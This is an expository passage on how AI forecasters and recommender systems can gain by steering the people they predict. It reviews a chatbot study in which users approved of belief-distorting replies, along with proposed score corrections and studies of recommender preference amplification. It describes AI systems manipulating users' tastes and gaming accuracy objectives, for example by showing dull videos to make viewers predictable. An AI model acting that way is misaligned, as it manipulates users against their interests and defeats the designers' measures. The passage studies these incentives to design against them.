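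Real conversations provide some evidence that users can approve of exchanges that may harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, replace her value judgements or lead her to act against her values. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common severe form, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received more thumbs-up than average. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers did not reliably disfavour such replies.

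Sharma and colleagues avoid the problem of choosing a baseline, because their definition doesn't count a change in behaviour as harmful in itself. Someone who takes up exercise for reasons she understands and endorses has lost nothing by it. But harm under this definition is hard to measure. A transcript seldom reveals what a person valued beforehand or what she did afterwards, so the study could mostly rate only the potential for harm. In some of the clearest cases, users sent messages that the chatbot had written for them, then came back and said they regretted it. A training penalty would need that information before the chatbot wrote the message.

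## Diversity and entropy constraints

A penalty on preference shift depends on an estimate of the tastes a person would otherwise have had. A designer can do without that estimate by rewarding uncertainty or variety directly. The usual measure is entropy. For outcomes with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, it is

H(q) = −Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ.

For a yes-or-no event, the entropy is 0 when the outcome is certain and 0.69 at even odds. Steering people toward regular behaviour lowers the entropy of what they do, so a reward for entropy could counteract the steering. Its effect depends heavily on whether the designer applies it to the forecast, to the outcome or to the items a recommender shows.

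### Rewarding uncertain forecasts

The forecast's own entropy is the easiest to reward, because the designer can calculate it from the forecast alone. With the logarithmic score and a bonus of weight λ, the forecaster of an event with probability q maximizes

q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p) + λH(p).

The best report p satisfies

q = p + λp(1 − p) ln(p / (1 − p)).

If λ is 1 and the true probability is 0.9, the forecaster reports about 0.71 and expects a total of 0.17. If the true probability is 0.5, it reports 0.5 and expects 0. It therefore still gains 0.17 by raising an event's probability from 0.5 to 0.9, compared with 0.37 without the bonus.

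| Weight of the bonus | Report when the true probability is 0.9 | Gain from moving an event from 0.5 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.03 |

A larger bonus weakens the incentive to steer only by pulling the forecasts toward 0.5. At a weight of 1, an event that is certain to happen gets a forecast of only 0.78. The incentive never disappears completely, because the earlier proof about flat scores applies to any formula that uses only the report and the outcome. A reader who knows λ could use the equation above to turn 0.71 back into 0.9, but a driver who hears 0.71 on the radio will probably take it as the predictor's actual estimate.

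The bonus is a form of regularization, which adds a term to the loss that doesn't depend on the data. Perdomo and colleagues showed that regularization can tighten their bound on the distance between performatively optimal and stable models. Oesterheld and colleagues reject regularization for probability forecasts because it makes the score improper, so the score fails to reward honesty even when forecasts don't influence the outcome.

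In the fuel town, the bonus happens to reduce the error. The logarithmic score alone leads to a report of 0.18 and a shortage rate of 0.29, an error of 11 percentage points. Adding a bonus of weight 1 raises the report to 0.45 and the rate to 0.425, which cuts the error to 2.5 points. The bonus helps here because it pulls the forecast up towards 0.5, while the reward for steering pulls it down. In a town that ignored forecasts and had a 90 per cent risk of shortage, the same bonus would cause an error of 19 points.

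### Adding back the outcome's uncertainty

A more precise correction starts from the two parts of the expected logarithmic score. If the outcome has distribution q and the forecast is p, then

Σ qᵢ ln pᵢ = −H(q) − D(q‖p), where D(q‖p) = Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ).

This follows from writing ln pᵢ as ln qᵢ − ln(qᵢ / pᵢ) and averaging. The divergence D(q‖p) measures the forecast's inaccuracy and is zero only when p = q. The entropy H(q) corresponds to the q(1 − q) term in squared error, and a forecaster can lower either by steering the outcome.

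Suppose the designer adds c times the outcome's entropy to the score. The expected total becomes

−D(f(p)‖p) − (1 − c)H(f(p)).

At c = 1, only the divergence remains. The best possible total is 0, and the forecaster reaches it at every fixed point and nowhere else. In the bank-run example, the self-fulfilling forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 have expected scores of −0.33, −0.67 and −0.33 under the plain logarithmic score. After the correction, all three score 0, so the forecaster has no reason to prefer one to another.

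Any other value of c leaves a reason to steer. These are the best reports in the fuel town:

| Share of outcome entropy added back (c) | Best report | Shortage rate that follows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Above c = 1, the forecaster gains by making the town harder to predict. As c grows, its report approaches 0.6, which would make the chance of a shortage 50 per cent. In the bank-run example, a forecaster with c = 2 would rank 0.6 highest of the three self-fulfilling answers because it makes the bank's survival most uncertain. For a recommender with the same objective, the expected score would be 0.69 for a viewer who opens cookery videos half the time and only 0.20 for one who opens them 95 per cent of the time. The recommender could raise its score by showing people clips they can't tell apart, so that they click at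 random.

In the fuel town, the exact correction gives the same answer as a stop-gradient, but it changes the score instead of the update rule. It therefore also removes the incentive to steer when the forecaster is trained by policy gradient, or when an outer loop selects forecasters by the corrected score.

#### Who could measure it

The designer sees whether the pumps ran dry, not how likely that was, so the entropy has to be estimated. The forecaster is a poor source for the estimate, because using its published figure replaces H(q) with H(p) and brings back the bonus for uncertain forecasts. Towns that never heard the forecast don't help either. Their uncertainty doesn't depend on what the forecaster publishes, so it only adds a constant to the score, which doesn't change the best report. The estimate has to describe people who heard the forecast and come from a source that the forecaster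 can influence only through the outcome. A well-informed rival that sees the published forecast meets this requirement, and subtracting the rival's score supplies the correction automatically.

Repeated outcomes can replace the rival. Suppose the designer publishes the same forecast in two towns that react alike but have independent shortages. Let y₁ and y₂ record the outcomes, with 1 for a shortage and 0 for none. Instead of averaging the two squared errors, the designer charges the forecaster

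(p − y₁)(p − y₂).

Because the outcomes are independent, the expected charge is (p − q)², which measures the forecast's inaccuracy and has no term for remaining uncertainty. In the fuel towns, the average charge is now 0.04 for a report of 0 and zero for a report of 0.4. Nobody has to estimate the uncertainty, so there is no estimator for the forecaster to mislead.

This seems to contradict the earlier proof, which also covers batches of outcomes. But the proof considers every joint distribution, including those in which the two towns' shortages are related. If their correlation is ρ, the expected charge is

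(p − q)² + ρq(1 − q),

so a fraction ρ of the reward for steering returns. With a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because one refinery supplies both towns, the best report is 0.2. With a correlation of two thirds or more, it is 0 again. A forecaster that could make one town run dry exactly when the other didn't would do better than an honest one.

The method also needs events that come in pairs, but an election happens only once and no viewer has an exact match. A service could compare two visits by the same viewer, but what she watches on the first may change what she wants on the second.

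### Variety on the page

Recommender designers more often put the constraint on what people see. One version maximizes the average score of the items shown plus 1/β times the entropy of the selection. If item x has score s(x), the best policy is the softmax rule, which shows x with probability proportional to e^(βs(x)). A small β gives nearly uniform recommendations, and a very large one almost always picks the top item.

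A fixed entropy bonus has less effect as scores grow. With β = 1 and two kinds of video that score 1 and 0, the service shows the higher-scoring kind 73 per cent of the time. If the viewer comes to like that kind more and its score rises to 3, its share rises to 95 per cent. A hard minimum on entropy could hold the share at 73 per cent, but it wouldn't stop the viewer's tastes from changing.

In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) analyse softmax recommenders in a model where seeing an item makes a user slightly more likely to enjoy it if she already leans towards it, and slightly less likely if she leans against it. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that the system's record of her preferences grows stronger at every step, provided that it doesn't start at zero and that the items vary along every feature the system tracks. The proof requires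 every item to have some chance of appearing, but the size of that chance doesn't matter, so the proof would also apply to uniformly random recommendations.

Simulations with 100,000 artificial items and with real film and song ratings tested four values of β between 0.5 and 2. In every case, the chance that a user would like an item moved towards 0 or 1, which makes the user easier to predict. Recommendations became concentrated faster with less exploration. More exploration made preferences move away from their starting point faster on the artificial items but slower on the real ratings.

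#### When random recommendations also change people

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) separate the user's part in this process from the recommender's. They call a user's interests degenerate if those interests eventually move arbitrarily far from where they began. In a simple version of their model, each time an item is shown, the user's interest in it changes from μ to (1 + k)μ + b. If k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k however often the item appears. If k is positive, interest almost always grows without limit, and the recommender controls only how fast it grows.

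Jiang and colleagues simulated a recommender that shows a user five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. A user with interest μ in an item clicks on it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−μ)). A click then changes her interest in the item by an amount between −0.01 and 0.01 that depends on the item, and ignoring the item has the opposite effect. They compared a recommender that knew her interests exactly, one that knew which items reinforced themselves fastest, two standard learning algorithms that explore, and one that chose at random. Her interests degenerated under all five. They changed fastest under the recommender that sought out the fastest-reinforcing items and slowest under the random one.

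The random recommender is slow mainly because it spreads its recommendations across all the items. It shows each item about 250 times in 5,000 steps, but even an item with the largest possible step must be shown at least 300 times to raise her chance of clicking from 50 to 95 per cent. Random exposure therefore delays her becoming predictable but doesn't prevent it. This complicates Carroll and colleagues' use of random recommendations as a baseline for natural preferences.

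A little randomness can even speed up the degeneration of a user's interests. When Jiang and colleagues added noise to the rankings of the recommender that knew the user's interests, her interests degenerated faster than without noise, because the noise exposed her to items that reinforced themselves more strongly than her initial favourites. Adding more noise then slowed the degeneration.

A steady supply of new items could stop degeneration, because no item then had to appear too often. When the pool grew from 100 items to 600 over 10,000 steps, degeneration stopped under random recommendations and nearly stopped under an algorithm that always tries unseen items first. The other exploring algorithm needed a pool that grew to about 50,000 items. The two recommenders with perfect knowledge changed the user at every growth rate, since they could ignore the new items.

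Kalimeris and colleagues object that this model treats items as unrelated, so a user's liking for one video gives no information about whether they will like a similar one. This objection weakens the case for a growing pool, because a thousand new cookery videos could reinforce one taste as effectively as a single video shown a thousand times. Both models also assume that exposure tends to strengthen existing tastes. Their results describe people who react this way and don't estimate how many people do.

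### Evidence on what people consume

The largest field experiment covered here tested personalized recommendations, the opposite of a diversity constraint. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) studied 852,937 Spotify subscribers who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, the app showed all of them a shelf of ten podcasts. One group saw podcasts chosen based on their music listening, and the other saw the most popular ones among people of the same age group, gender and country.

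Personalization raised the number of podcasts streamed by 28.9 per cent. Among people who streamed at least one, the entropy of their podcast categories was 11.5 per cent lower in the personalized group. That comparison isn't strictly causal, because personalization also changed who started listening. In a revised version of the paper, Holtz and colleagues estimate that personalization lowered entropy by 11.3 per cent for people who would have listened either way. Those people streamed slightly fewer podcasts with personalization, so the whole increase came from new listeners.

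While each listener's choices narrowed, listeners became more different from one another, by 6 per cent on the researchers' measure. The narrowing helps a predictor that knows each person's history, but the growing differences between listeners make the task harder for one that knows only the average listener. Holtz and colleagues illustrate the reverse pattern with four users who at first each consume a different item, A, B, C or D, and later all consume both A and B. Each person's consumption becomes more varied, but the group's becomes less varied. They discuss a similar result from an experiment by Lee and Hosanagar, in which recommendations reduced variety across the group but left individual variety unchanged or slightly higher.

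The Spotify trial gives mixed evidence on whether people's tastes changed. During the experiment, entropy was also 3.3 per cent lower for podcasts that people found elsewhere in the app, which suggests some effect on what they looked for. But the differences between the groups shrank quickly once the trial ended, and some disappeared. The trial tested only two weeks of narrower recommendations, so it can't show what years of them would do.

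Simulations cover longer periods, but their conclusions depend on which comparison the researcher makes. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) used Amazon purchase records and concluded that feedback loops make individual purchases more varied while concentrating overall demand on a few popular products. The same group reinterpreted the finding about individual purchases in *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), which simulated 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music service Last.fm and regularly retrained the recommenders on the simulated choices. When the researchers held fixed how often users followed recommendations, individual variety fell over time with every recommender on both datasets. But when they compared users at the end of the runs, those who followed recommendations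 more often could appear to have more varied consumption.

A diversity audit that compared heavy and light users of recommendations on a single day could therefore show an improvement while everyone's choices were narrowing. How often users followed recommendations mainly affected their level of variety, not its downward trend. Some of the narrowing probably comes from the way the researchers modelled unaided choice rather than from the recommenders, because when simulated users chose for themselves, they drew 80 per cent of their options from globally popular items and their own past favourites.

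Feedback can also affect some groups more than others. In an offline simulation, *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020) found that repeated recommendations reduced overall variety and made groups of users more alike. The feedback had a stronger effect on women, who were a minority in the data.

### Steering within the permitted variety

None of these studies measures how predictable people become once a service has to show them varied items, and variety alone doesn't settle it. If K stands for everything the predictor knows when it makes its forecast, the entropy of a person's choice Y splits into

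H(Y) = I(Y; K) + H(Y | K).

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that the predictor's knowledge removes. The second is the uncertainty that remains, and only this limits the predictor's accuracy. For example, someone who watches cookery on weekdays and football at weekends has a category entropy of 0.60, but a predictor that knows the day of the week can predict the category without error.

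A rule about the page's contents constrains the viewer's predictability even less directly. Suppose a service must fill half of each page with cookery videos and half with travel videos, and a viewer opens 95 per cent of the cookery videos. If the travel videos are good enough that she opens half of them, the average squared error of an honest forecast is about 0.15. If the service picks travel videos so dull that she opens only 5 per cent, the error falls to about 0.05, and the page still satisfies the rule. The dull videos may also put her off travel, narrowing her tastes.

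A variety rule therefore limits how a recommender can steer the viewer but doesn't remove its incentive to do so. An outer loop that selected recommenders by accuracy would favour those that found the dull videos. Varied pages can also make the viewer easier to predict without changing her, by revealing tastes she already had.

A designer can close particular loopholes by penalizing certain content. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) reports that such a penalty may not change the best policy if the objective ignores how recommendations change preferences. A direct limit is cruder but can work. Kalimeris and colleagues tested one on Facebook users when more than a quarter of the videos they had been shown over a week were borderline sexual content. For about 37,000 of these users, Facebook multiplied the ranking scores of such videos by 0.1. Over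 three weeks, they saw progressively less of this content than a control group of the same size, and their overall interaction with Facebook rose by up to 2 per cent. The trial shows that limiting one kind of content need not reduce engagement. It did not measure whether these users' tastes broadened or their other choices became more regular.

The designer could instead set a minimum for H(Y | K), the uncertainty about the viewer's choices that remains after the predictor has used everything it knows. Offering a selection of dull videos would not satisfy this minimum, because the rule applies to the viewer's choices rather than to the page. But a viewer who discovers that she loves jazz and plays it every evening would also violate the rule, and the service would have to change her taste to make her less predictable.
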